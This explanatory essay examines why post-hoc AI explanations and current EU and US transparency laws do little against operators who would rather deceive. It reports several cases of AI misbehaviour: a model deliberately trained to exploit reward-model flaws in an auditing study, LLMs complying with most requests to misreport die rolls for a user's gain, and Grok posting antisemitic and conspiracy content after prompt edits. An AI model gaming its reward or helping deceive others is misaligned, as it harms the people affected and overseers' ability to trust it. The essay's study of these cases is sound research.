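Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant 70 points if she earns at least $40,000 or owes at most $5,000, and 30 points otherwise. The bank lends to anyone with at least 50 points. An applicant who earns $32,000 and owes $9,000 gets 30 points and no loan. Real models combine dozens or hundreds of inputs in ways nobody can describe in a sentence, so banks use post-hoc methods to explain them.

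*Feature attribution* divides the result among the inputs. SHAP, a popular method, starts from reference applicants, swaps in the refused applicant's details one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change in score that each detail causes. Take a single reference applicant who earns $45,000 and owes $3,000, and so has 70 points. Lowering the income to $32,000 costs nothing, because the small debt still earns 70 points, and raising the debt then costs 40. In the opposite order, the debt costs nothing and the income costs 40. The average is 20 points each, so income and debt appear to matter equally. Other reference applicants give other answers:

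| Reference applicant | Points lost to income | Points lost to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Earns $45,000, owes $3,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Earns $45,000, owes $9,000 | 40 | 0 |
| Earns $32,000, owes $3,000 | 0 | 40 |

A method that tests only tiny changes in her figures would show that neither input mattered, because another $500 of income would still leave her with 30 points.

A *counterfactual explanation* gives a small change that would have reversed the decision. For example, a loan applicant would have been approved with $8,000 more income or $4,000 less debt. The change in debt is smaller in dollars, but the change in income is smaller as a percentage (25% against 44%). By choosing the measure, the bank decides which of the two changes the applicant hears about.

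Suppose the model also gives 70 points to anyone who lives in a certain part of town. She would have got the loan if she had lived there, which could support a discrimination claim. The bank can truthfully tell her that she was refused because of her income, without mentioning her address.

### The case against relying on explanations

Bordt and colleagues argue from three premises that post-hoc explanations fail when the giver and receiver have opposed interests:

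1. An explanation helps its recipient only if it is true. A false reason won't help her to contest the decision or to do better next time.
2. A complex model has no unique true reason for a decision. Each method makes its own assumptions about what counts as a contribution, and nothing in the model settles which assumptions are right.
3. The operator chooses the method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, and it gains if nobody can contest the answer.

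The operator can therefore pick whichever plausible explanation suits it. Researchers have also repeatedly shown that operators can manipulate explanations, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

To support the claim that no unique reason exists, they trained a model on 1994 US census data to predict from 12 facts whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then used four methods to explain the same prediction for the same person, and the explanations differed markedly. One method, SHAP, gave a large role to the person's age, while another, DiCE, gave the largest role to capital gains. In a German credit dataset with 20 facts about each borrower, there were more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each borrower.

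Explanations also depend on the choice of model. Two models of diabetes progression agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. On breast cancer data, the explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a model trained on random labels.

These are small textbook datasets, and disagreement between methods doesn't make every explanation acceptable. Simple checks can rule out a method that ignores the model, and no accurate method could attribute a decision to the applicant's surname if the model never sees it. But the loan example suggests that the first premise is too weak, because every reason the bank could give the applicant was true and she could still not be told the one she needed.

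A regulator could prescribe one explanation method instead of letting banks choose. US credit rules include sample methods but allow others, according to O'Shaughnessy. Even with a prescribed method, a bank could choose among equally accurate models that produce different explanations.

### Testing the decisions instead

An examiner can check whether an explanation fits the model only if she can submit cases and see the results. Bordt and colleagues point out that she then no longer needs the explanation. She can resubmit the refused application with only the address changed, or run thousands of applications of her own choosing and compare refusal rates between groups. Designing the tests herself gives her an advantage, but Bordt and colleagues concede that researchers still have to establish which legal questions such tests can answer.

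Sometimes the record of past decisions is enough to reveal what the operator intended. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission compared results across people who had applied to the tutoring company iTutorGroup and showed that its hiring software filtered out applicants over 55. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023 (Stewart 2026, *Beyond Explanation*). Few accidents would produce a sharp cutoff at one age, so the pattern was fairly good evidence that somebody had written a rule.

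Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Challengers who obtained some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases that had ended, and those who obtained none succeeded in one of 11. Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which cases get that far. One person coded all the cases, and a case could count as having "partial" access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, which is close to having a good case. Even with full access to the evidence, challengers lost all six cases against online platforms because a US law shields platforms from liability.

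Two proposals would let the people affected do the testing themselves. Stewart wants them to have a right to submit altered versions of their own case and see whether the result changes, without seeing the model's internals. Huang and Grote (2026) make nearly the same proposal in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They regard counterfactuals as easy to produce and easy for laypeople to understand, but poor at exposing errors in the data or the computation, so they would let each person try a limited number of her own. This answers much of the objection about who chooses the counterfactuals, because the loan applicant could try a different address. But she would first have to suspect that her address mattered, which an examiner with thousands of cases would not need to do.

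### Even an honest explanation tells the recipient little

Research from 2025 and 2026 has moved the argument away from the provider's motives. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* by Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025, revised November 2026) begins with all the models the recipient thinks the bank might be using. Learning the decision rules out some of them. An explanation is *informative* if it narrows what the remaining models could decide about other cases.

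They prove that common explanations exclude nothing in this sense if the model could be arbitrarily complex. The applicant learns that $8,000 more income would have got her the loan, but for all she knows, $8,100 more would have led to another refusal. This is true even if she receives many such explanations and the bank is honest. The explanations become informative if she also knows that the model is simple, for example a decision tree with only a few levels. A counterfactual is also informative if it is guaranteed to be the nearest one, because then no smaller change would have altered the decision. Practical methods search for a near counterfactual but don't guarantee that it is the nearest.

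The proof concerns only what the recipient can rule out with certainty, which is a strict standard. She might still make a good guess, and Günther and colleagues leave arguments from probability to future work. The proof therefore doesn't show that explanations are worthless to everyone. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) defends them against critics who call them mere rationalisations, and a doctor who can compare an explanation with the patient in front of her is in a much better position to judge it than a loan applicant.

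Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, asked what a person would need to get a decision overturned. An explanation that defies common sense, such as one in which asking for a larger loan improves her chances, shows that the model goes wrong somewhere near her case. It doesn't show that the model is wrong about her. They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision-maker:

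- Equally good models disagree about her.
- The operator holds wrong information about her, and correcting it would change the result.
- The operator ignored a further fact that would outweigh the rest.

This advice is useful against an operator that wants to decide correctly. It assumes that decision-makers remain committed to their own principles and will therefore give way when the evidence is good enough.

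A misleading explanation does not prove bad faith. In *When Explanations Deceive*, Tekkesinoglu (2026) describes a grey area in which providers know a method's limits and ignore or exploit them, and says auditors find this hard to tell from an honest choice.

### The model's reasons and the operator's purpose

Bordt and colleagues suggest that a society unwilling to give operators any discretion should forbid black-box models and favour simple ones that people can read. The bank's loan rule is that simple, so an applicant who read it would see the clause about the part of town. She still wouldn't know whether the bank had added it to keep out an ethnic group or because borrowers elsewhere had defaulted more often.

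An explanation of a model's decision connects its inputs to its output, but the evidence of the operator's purpose lies in the instructions people gave, the targets they set, the thresholds they moved, the contracts they signed and the messages they sent one another. A contract that pays a software vendor a share of every rejected claim is better evidence of purpose than SHAP values. Marketing can also be evidence. One rental pricing algorithm used for unlawful price fixing had been advertised as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price".

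People who want a dishonest result may avoid writing it down. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this with dice. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they rolled. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a machine in one of three ways.

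| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each roll, such as "if 2, report 6" | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated more when the instructions were vaguer. The researchers think a vague goal spares people the discomfort of spelling out the lie. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who delegated were almost the same.

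The measure was somewhat strict for people who used the dial, since any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating. The stakes were also only a few cents, and no particular person lost the money. Still, the pattern suggests that an operator's intent can be hard to find in their instructions. A disclosed rule that reports every two as a six proves dishonesty, but a disclosed dial set to "maximize profit" looks like ordinary business, and far more people cheated with the dial.

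In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in plain language for a human or an AI model. About a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, and participants didn't ask for more of it from machines than from people. About half of the humans refused to cheat fully when told to, although they earned money for complying. According to the working paper by Köbis and colleagues, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of such requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%. Adding a warning reduced the models' compliance. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, but an operator who wants the cheating would be unlikely to add it.

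These models are old, and current ones may refuse more or less often. If current models still mostly comply, an operator that replaces clerks with software removes people who might have refused or later become whistleblowers.

### Grok's published instructions

Chatbot operators often write down what they want in a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the chatbot receives with each conversation. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing the system prompts for its chatbot Grok.

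On 14 May 2025 somebody edited the prompt of the Grok account on X, and for a few hours the bot brought up "white genocide" in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. xAI said the edit was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The company promised to publish its prompts so that the public could comment on every change. It also admitted that the editor had bypassed its review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

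In July the public prompts did show a change of direction. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), written for the fact-checkers PolitiFact, recounts how Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports complaints from users who had also noticed a new instruction to assume that media viewpoints were biased.

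But xAI itself blamed the antisemitic posts on a different instruction, which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison found that this text did not appear in the history of the published prompts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that xAI attributed the episode to a faulty update involving outdated code, so the omission may have been an oversight. Willison blamed xAI's manual process for publishing its prompts and recommended an automatic one. Whatever the cause, anyone relying on the published prompts would not have seen the instruction that xAI held responsible.

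The next model, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, although its prompt did not tell it to, according to the AI news site The Decoder. xAI explained that the model reasoned it had no opinions of its own, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. Willison reported that xAI added a line to the prompt against this and published the change. So a model can have a bias that its published prompt does not show and that the operator perhaps never wanted.

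*The New York Times* ran past versions of the prompts on 41 political questions and compared the answers, according to The Decoder. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mainly on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues (FlowingData, 2025). xAI was evidently trying to steer the answers, but it only partly succeeded.

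The tests measured the effect of the instructions, but the best evidence of their aim came from Musk. When Grok called misinformation and disinformation the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his, according to WUSF (2025). The published prompts, the tests and Musk's posts together make a convincing case that xAI adjusted Grok's politics on purpose. People disagree about whether such a tilt is a harm, and Musk had announced it, so publishing the prompts carried little risk for xAI. An operator that wanted to hide its aim would have put the instruction somewhere other than the published prompts.

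Grok's website accidentally exposed the prompts of several personas, including one told to convince users of conspiracy theories such as rule by "a secret global cabal", according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

A developer can also train a purpose into a model without stating it in any prompt. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether investigators could find such a purpose. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automated systems that score models' answers during training, even where this made its answers worse for users. They then asked four teams that did not know the objective to investigate the model.

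Three teams could examine the model's internal parameters and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only question the model, as a customer would, and did not find it. This one failure could have been bad luck rather than lack of access, but it fits the rest of the evidence. The developer had left traces of the objective in the training data, and a team that could not see the data could only hope that the model's answers would reveal it. Regulators given only a customer's access to a system will probably be in the same position.

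### What to ask the insurer for

In the threshold case, even complete access to the model would not reveal the insurer's intent, because that lay in the managers' choice of cut-off. If the insurer explained a single rejection, it might attribute the low score to a missing referral letter. It could give the same explanation if it had set the cut-off in good faith.

Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision *epistemically correct* if it follows from the true probability and the decision-maker's chosen threshold. If the insurer pays only claims with more than a 90% chance of being valid, it rejects every claim with an 80% chance, and all of these rejections are epistemically correct even though eight in ten of the claims are valid. A patient can still win with evidence that settles her own case, such as her doctor's notes. But Freiesleben and colleagues treat the threshold as the decision-maker's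 ethical choice, and they deliberately leave challenges to such choices out of their account.

The independent doctors' review would establish the harm without any explanation. To establish the purpose, investigators should ask for whatever the managers looked at when they moved the cut-off. A competent team tries several cut-offs on past claims first, and its results might look like this invented example:

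| Cut-off | Invalid claims rejected | Valid claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6,000 | 900 |
| 90% | 7,000 | 10,000 |

Managers who had this table and moved the cut-off from 50% to 90% chose to reject 9,100 more valid claims to stop 1,000 more invalid ones, which they would struggle to defend as fraud prevention. If no such table exists, investigators can ask why nobody made one. Its absence at least points towards negligence or wilful blindness.

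The managers might instead have told an automated system to cut payouts by 5% and let it find the cut-off. The records would then contain an ordinary business target and nothing about valid claims, much like the dial in the dice experiment. A regulator could make this harder by requiring every insurer to state in writing, before it changes a cut-off, how many valid claims it expects the change to reject. Managers would then have to write something closer to the experiment's explicit rule than to its dial. About 75% of participants stayed honest with the explicit rule, compared with about 15% with the dial. Nobody has tested whether this difference holds when the gain is millions of dollars instead of a few cents.

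## What do AI transparency laws require of an operator who would rather lie?

Lawmakers have so far required operators to disclose only facts less awkward than the number of valid claims a new cut-off will reject. Seven laws from the EU, California and New York show what companies must disclose. Whether each law would work on an operator that lies whenever it benefits from it depends on who produces the information, who checks it, who can act on it, what the operator stands to lose by lying, and who is exempt.

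Under all seven, the regulated company produces the information about itself, as factories did for the Toxics Release Inventory. Only New York City requires an outside auditor, and the employer hires that auditor. The other answers vary more. This is the position in early December 2026, with the highest fine that each law allows:

| Law | In force? | Who checks | Highest fine | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
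| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No. Starts in December 2027 for listed uses, and in 2028 for AI in regulated products | Mostly the provider itself, then national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Uses not on the list; military and national security |
| EU AI Act, labelling | Yes, since August 2026 (older generators since 2 December) | National authorities, and the EU's AI Office for some systems | €15 million or 3% | Some police work |
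| EU right to an explanation (GDPR) | Yes | Data protection authorities and courts | €20 million or 4% | Decisions that a person really makes |
| California AB 2013, training data | Yes, since January 2026 | No agency assigned | $2,500 per violation | Security, aircraft and defence systems |
| California SB 53, most powerful models | Yes, since January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Developers earning $500 million a year or less, for most duties |
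| New York RAISE Act, most powerful models | No. Starts in January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million | Same revenue limit, for most duties |
| New York City Local Law 144, hiring tools | Yes, since July 2023 | Auditor hired by the employer, then a city agency | $1,500 per violation per day | Tools that don't dominate the decision |
| New York State, personalised prices | Yes, since November 2025 | State attorney general, after complaints | $1,000 per violation | Insurers, financial institutions, some subscriptions |

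The threshold insurer would escape almost all of these requirements. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers health insurers when they assess risk and set prices, but not when they decide claims. AB 2013, SB 53 and the RAISE Act concern generative or very large models, Local Law 144 concerns hiring, and the pricing law exempts insurers. That leaves the EU right to an explanation, which each patient would have to invoke separately. Insurance and contract law would still forbid the insurer to reject valid claims, but the transparency laws would do little to help anyone find out that it was doing so.

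### The EU AI Act's late start

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its duties were due to apply two years later. In July 2026 the EU amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring, welfare and policing, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Until then, the operator of such a system can stay silent without breaking the Act's rules on high-risk systems.

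When the rules apply, the company that makes a system (the provider) will have to tell deployers how accurate it is and what risks it carries. Deployers will have to tell people that a listed system is helping to make decisions about them. They will also have to report serious incidents, which means a deployer that is causing the incidents on purpose would have to report itself.

For most of the listed uses, the provider judges its own compliance, so the Act requires no outside check before the system goes on sale. The provider may also conclude that a system in a listed area isn't high-risk, for example because it only prepares files for a human. It can't do this if the system profiles people.

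Providers must register high-risk systems in an EU database, as must public bodies that use them, but private deployers need not. Most of the database will be public, though only the European Commission and national supervisors will be able to read the section on systems for policing, migration and border control. A decent reason for this secrecy is that smugglers could use a public description to avoid detection. But a journalist who suspects that a border agency chose a system because it discriminates could not look it up. Any check on the agency through the database would depend on the supervisors, who must at least be independent of the police and border agencies.

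The Act's fines are large, but they add only a small penalty for lying about a breach. A company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to 3%, or €60 million, for breaking the high-risk rules, and up to 1%, or €20 million, for giving an authority misleading information. Assuming the two fines add up, the company risks up to €60 million if it admits a breach and up to €80 million if it lies and is caught. Ignoring whatever it earns from the breach, lying is then the better choice financially unless authorities catch more than three lies in four. Authorities may fine a cooperative company less, which would make honesty more attractive.

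### Labels and bans

The Act's labelling duties are already in force. Chatbot makers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work must say so. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

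A fraudster who clones a voice won't label the recording. The duty to mark AI output is more promising because it falls on the company that makes the generator, which authorities can find and fine. It fails if the fraudster strips out the mark or runs a model whose maker ignores EU law.

The Act bans some practices outright. Since February 2025 it has banned, among other things, using AI to manipulate people into harmful decisions, to exploit weaknesses due to age or disability, or to predict that someone will commit a crime purely from their personality profile. Bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, which would be €140 million for the company with €2 billion in turnover.

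A ban penalises the harm itself, so unlike a disclosure duty, which penalises only silence or lies, it also applies to an operator who would willingly disclose the practice and continue. The ban on manipulation covers systems that have either the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour, so an authority doesn't have to prove what the operator intended. Somebody still has to discover the practice, and registers and incident reports could help with that once they exist.

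### The right to an explanation

EU data protection law, the GDPR, has for years entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. Companies and regulators disagreed about what that meant until the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian case in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit-information firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated her a poor risk. She asked how the firm had reached the rating, and it claimed trade secrecy.

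The court decided that the firm had to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation leaves the operator free to mention income and omit the address, as the bank in the loan example could.

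The ruling on trade secrets is more useful against a liar. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much of it the applicant sees. An official can therefore compare the explanation with the real method, and the GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of turnover. But this check happens only when somebody complains and the company claims secrecy, so a company that sends a plausible but false explanation may never face it.

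An operator can also try to avoid the duty by having an employee approve each decision. The court made this harder in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The AI Act's right to an explanation is broader and covers decisions that people make with the help of a listed high-risk system. It will apply to few decisions before the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

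### What the largest developers must publish

California's SB 53 covers developers of the most powerful AI models. The largest must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report with each new model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days.

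Unusually, SB 53 directly forbids lying. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risks of its models, unless it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds. It is much easier for a prosecutor to prove a violation than to prove that a model was dangerous, because an internal test result that contradicts the published report would be enough.

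The law is weak on what the developer must disclose and who checks it. The developer writes its own framework, so it can make vague promises that are hard to break. It may redact trade secrets and security details. It must disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing the model, but it doesn't have to involve any. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that faces the full duties.

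New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties from 1 January 2027, requiring large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

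New York is better set up to check what developers report. The Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, gets broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A specialist office that deals with the same few companies every year can learn what a dishonest report looks like, but it is hard to predict whether it will get the staff to do so.

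### Training data and three gaps

AB 2013, California's other law, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. They must describe the sources and say whether the data include personal information or copyrighted works. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines this law and the EU's data rules and finds three gaps between what lawmakers want and what they get. Its criticism is similar to that in co-author Daniel Ho's research on restaurant grades.

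The *specification gap* is that the facts developers must disclose don't serve the law's stated purpose. Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a developer trained its model on her book. Under AB 2013, she would learn that the data include copyrighted works, which is true of almost any large collection of web pages. She needs what Shen and colleagues call membership access, the ability to submit a text and learn whether it was in the data, but no current law requires it. An auditor checking whether the data represent a population fairly would need a large random sample or the whole dataset. Even that wouldn't settle whether the finished model treats people fairly, because developers can correct for skewed data during training.

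The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what companies must disclose and what anyone makes them disclose accurately. Advocates of AI transparency often cite nutrition labels as a model, so Shen and colleagues looked at how US officials enforce the rules for those labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture both later stopped checking labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained two court injunctions for misleading labels.

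The vitamin figure is more than 30 years old, and vitamin content varies between batches, so many of those labels were probably careless rather than dishonest. But a company that wanted to lie on its labels would have concluded from two injunctions in ten years that it was unlikely to face one. Under federal law, competitors can sue over such labels but consumers can't. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a drink that POM said contained very little pomegranate. AI developers seem less likely to challenge one another over training data, since each would invite the same questions about its own.

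AB 2013 is weaker than the food rules. It names no enforcement agency and sets no standard format. The attorney general can probably act under California's general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue only if they lost money because of the failure to disclose, which is harder to prove than a loss from the training itself. The EU has a common template for data summaries, and the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

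Even a rational company that usually obeys the law might not comply. Shen and colleagues point out that an honest disclosure can expose a developer to copyright and privacy claims far larger than the penalty for breaking the disclosure rule. US courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful copyright infringement, so a developer that disclosed training on 1,000 pirated books would risk up to $150 million. If it said nothing, it would risk $2,500 per violation, and a court would decide how to count the violations. In the small model, the penalty for concealment is tiny compared with the liability that disclosure could bring, so the developer conceals unless detection is very likely.

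The incentive to lie grows as the required disclosure becomes more specific. A developer loses almost nothing by admitting that its data include some copyrighted works, because every developer's data do, but it would lose a great deal by listing the pirated books. Requiring more specific disclosures would make the law more useful to novelists but also give developers a much stronger reason to lie, so lawmakers who demand more detail need to pay for more checking.

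The *impact gap* remains even if the disclosures are useful and true. Few people can understand a full account of how a developer gathered and processed its data, and those who can may find that every good model was trained in much the same way, so they have no real alternative to switch to. Companies may also respond in unhelpful ways. When US law required food makers to declare sesame, more products began to list it, since declaring it carries less legal risk than not declaring it. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can explain them to everyone else.

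### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144 has the longest record of the AI-specific laws in the table. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must commission a yearly bias audit, post a summary online and notify candidates. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the women's ratio is 0.7. US employment regulators treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign.

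The law requires the employer to publish the 0.7 but not to improve it. Publishing it could lead to a discrimination lawsuit, however, which puts the employer in a similar position to the developer with the pirated books. The audit also doesn't cover age, so it would have missed the filter against applicants over 55 in the iTutorGroup case.

*Null Compliance* (2024), summarised in Consumer Reports' *New Research*, reports a study in which students searched employers' websites for up to 30 minutes each. Of 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit (5%) and 12 had posted a notice (4%). The study's title refers to the difficulty of interpreting a missing audit. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, weighs it above every other criterion or lets it overrule human judgement, and the employer decides whether that is so. Outsiders therefore can't tell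 whether a website with no audit belongs to a lawbreaker, a company that uses no such tool, or one that has decided its recruiters make the final decision.

Most of the audits that employers posted showed no ratio below the warning line. Consumer Reports mentions forthcoming research suggesting that many hiring tools do worse. The most likely explanation for the difference is that employers with bad results did not post them, although better-run companies may also be more likely to comply.

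The city agency in charge, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. The agency hadn't consulted the city's own technology office or used its own enforcement workbook.

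These faults are easier to fix than the law's definition of a hiring tool. The agency accepted most of the recommendations and promised to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools before the agency contacts them. No large fine under Local Law 144 seems to have become public.

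The law changed some behaviour even without enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using automated tools altogether. That could help applicants if the abandoned tools were biased, but the employers who give up a tool for fear of an unenforced law are presumably the cautious ones. An employer who had chosen a tool because it kept certain people out would have noticed that nobody was checking, and so would have had little reason to stop using it.

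### Personalised prices, from notice to ban

New York State requires sellers that set a price using a customer's personal data to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued on free-speech grounds. The judge dismissed the case because the sentence is factual, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Now Enforceable in New York*, and the law took effect in November 2025.

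The notice is well designed in one respect, which is that shoppers see it before they pay and can look elsewhere, like diners who see a hygiene grade at the door. It doesn't show whether the price is higher or lower than other people's, or which data the seller used.

Catching a seller that omits the notice is harder, because an unlabelled personal price looks like any other price. Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025) reports that the attorney general advises shoppers to compare their prices with what others are offered for the same product. If somebody notices and complains, the attorney general must first send a warning letter and allow time to correct the fault, according to Kelley Drye's *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Law Takes Effect*. A seller that omits the notice for a year and adds it when the letter arrives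 pays no penalty under this law. The grace period protects a shop with a faulty website, but it also gives a dishonest seller an incentive to wait for the letter before complying.

Lawmakers have already moved from requiring notices to banning surveillance pricing. The state legislature passed a ban in June 2026, though the governor had not signed it by mid-November. Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 for its own ban on 12 November. Seattle, New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland have bans too. Smalley notes that lawmakers are acting although public evidence of the practice is still limited. A year of compulsory notices evidently hadn't produced much evidence, though the bans suggest that voters disliked the practice enough without it. The city can fine a seller $1,000 for each violation,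 but it will face the same difficulty in telling a personal price from an ordinary one.

US law limits the speech that lawmakers can compel. In November 2026, New York Governor Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made AI companies warn users that answers may be inaccurate, partly because it would have covered artistic works that nobody expects to be factual (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it. Requiring a seller to state a narrow fact about its own conduct seems to be much safer in court than requiring a general warning, and it is also more useful against deliberate harm.

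### Employees who know

If officials rarely check, an employee may have the best chance of exposing a lie. SB 53 protects employees of large developers who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it requires the companies to give them an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. But it covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing critical safety risks. An engineer on another team who finds a falsified report would have to rely on California's general protection for workers who report lawbreaking.

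The EU's rules are broader. Its Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. If a company dismisses someone after a report, it has to prove that it had another reason. The EU's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. Much of what an insider at a company with a high-risk system could reveal won't breach the AI Act until December 2027, but she can already report any mishandling of personal data.

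The lack of SEC-style whistleblower rewards matters most for the employees who know about deliberate harm, because they tend to be senior, well paid and partly to blame.

### The case for starting with disclosure

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the strongest official argument for these laws. A group of academics wrote it at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom after he vetoed a stricter bill. It argues that governments know too little about how developers test and safeguard their models to write good detailed rules, and that compulsory disclosure gives them the evidence at a modest cost. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually wary of regulation, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. It notes that Illinois has now joined California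 and New York with a similar law.

The California report doesn't assume that companies are honest. It cites tobacco companies, which knew far more about the dangers of smoking than they told the public. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish what they know and others test it, through independent evaluations, legal protection for outside researchers, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Shen and colleagues don't really disagree. Rishi Bommasani helped write both documents, and both treat a disclosure that nobody can check as a poor one.

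SB 53 adopted the publishing, incident-reporting and whistleblower-protection requirements but left independent evaluation up to the developer. California therefore relies on developers' disclosures with only partial means of verifying them. This is a reasonable start if legislators add the missing verification later, but in the meantime a company that intends to mislead them would be supplying the evidence they use to write the next law.

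Starting with disclosure makes sense for catastrophic misuse of a model, because nobody yet knows which safeguards work best against it. But legislators don't need to gather evidence before deciding whether an insurer may reject claims it knows to be valid.

Congress may prevent the states from taking a second step. A bipartisan House draft would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override them, but it would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Against a developer willing to publish false reports, the power to block its models would be far more useful than the state duties it replaced, provided that the officials using it did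 not have to rely on those same reports.

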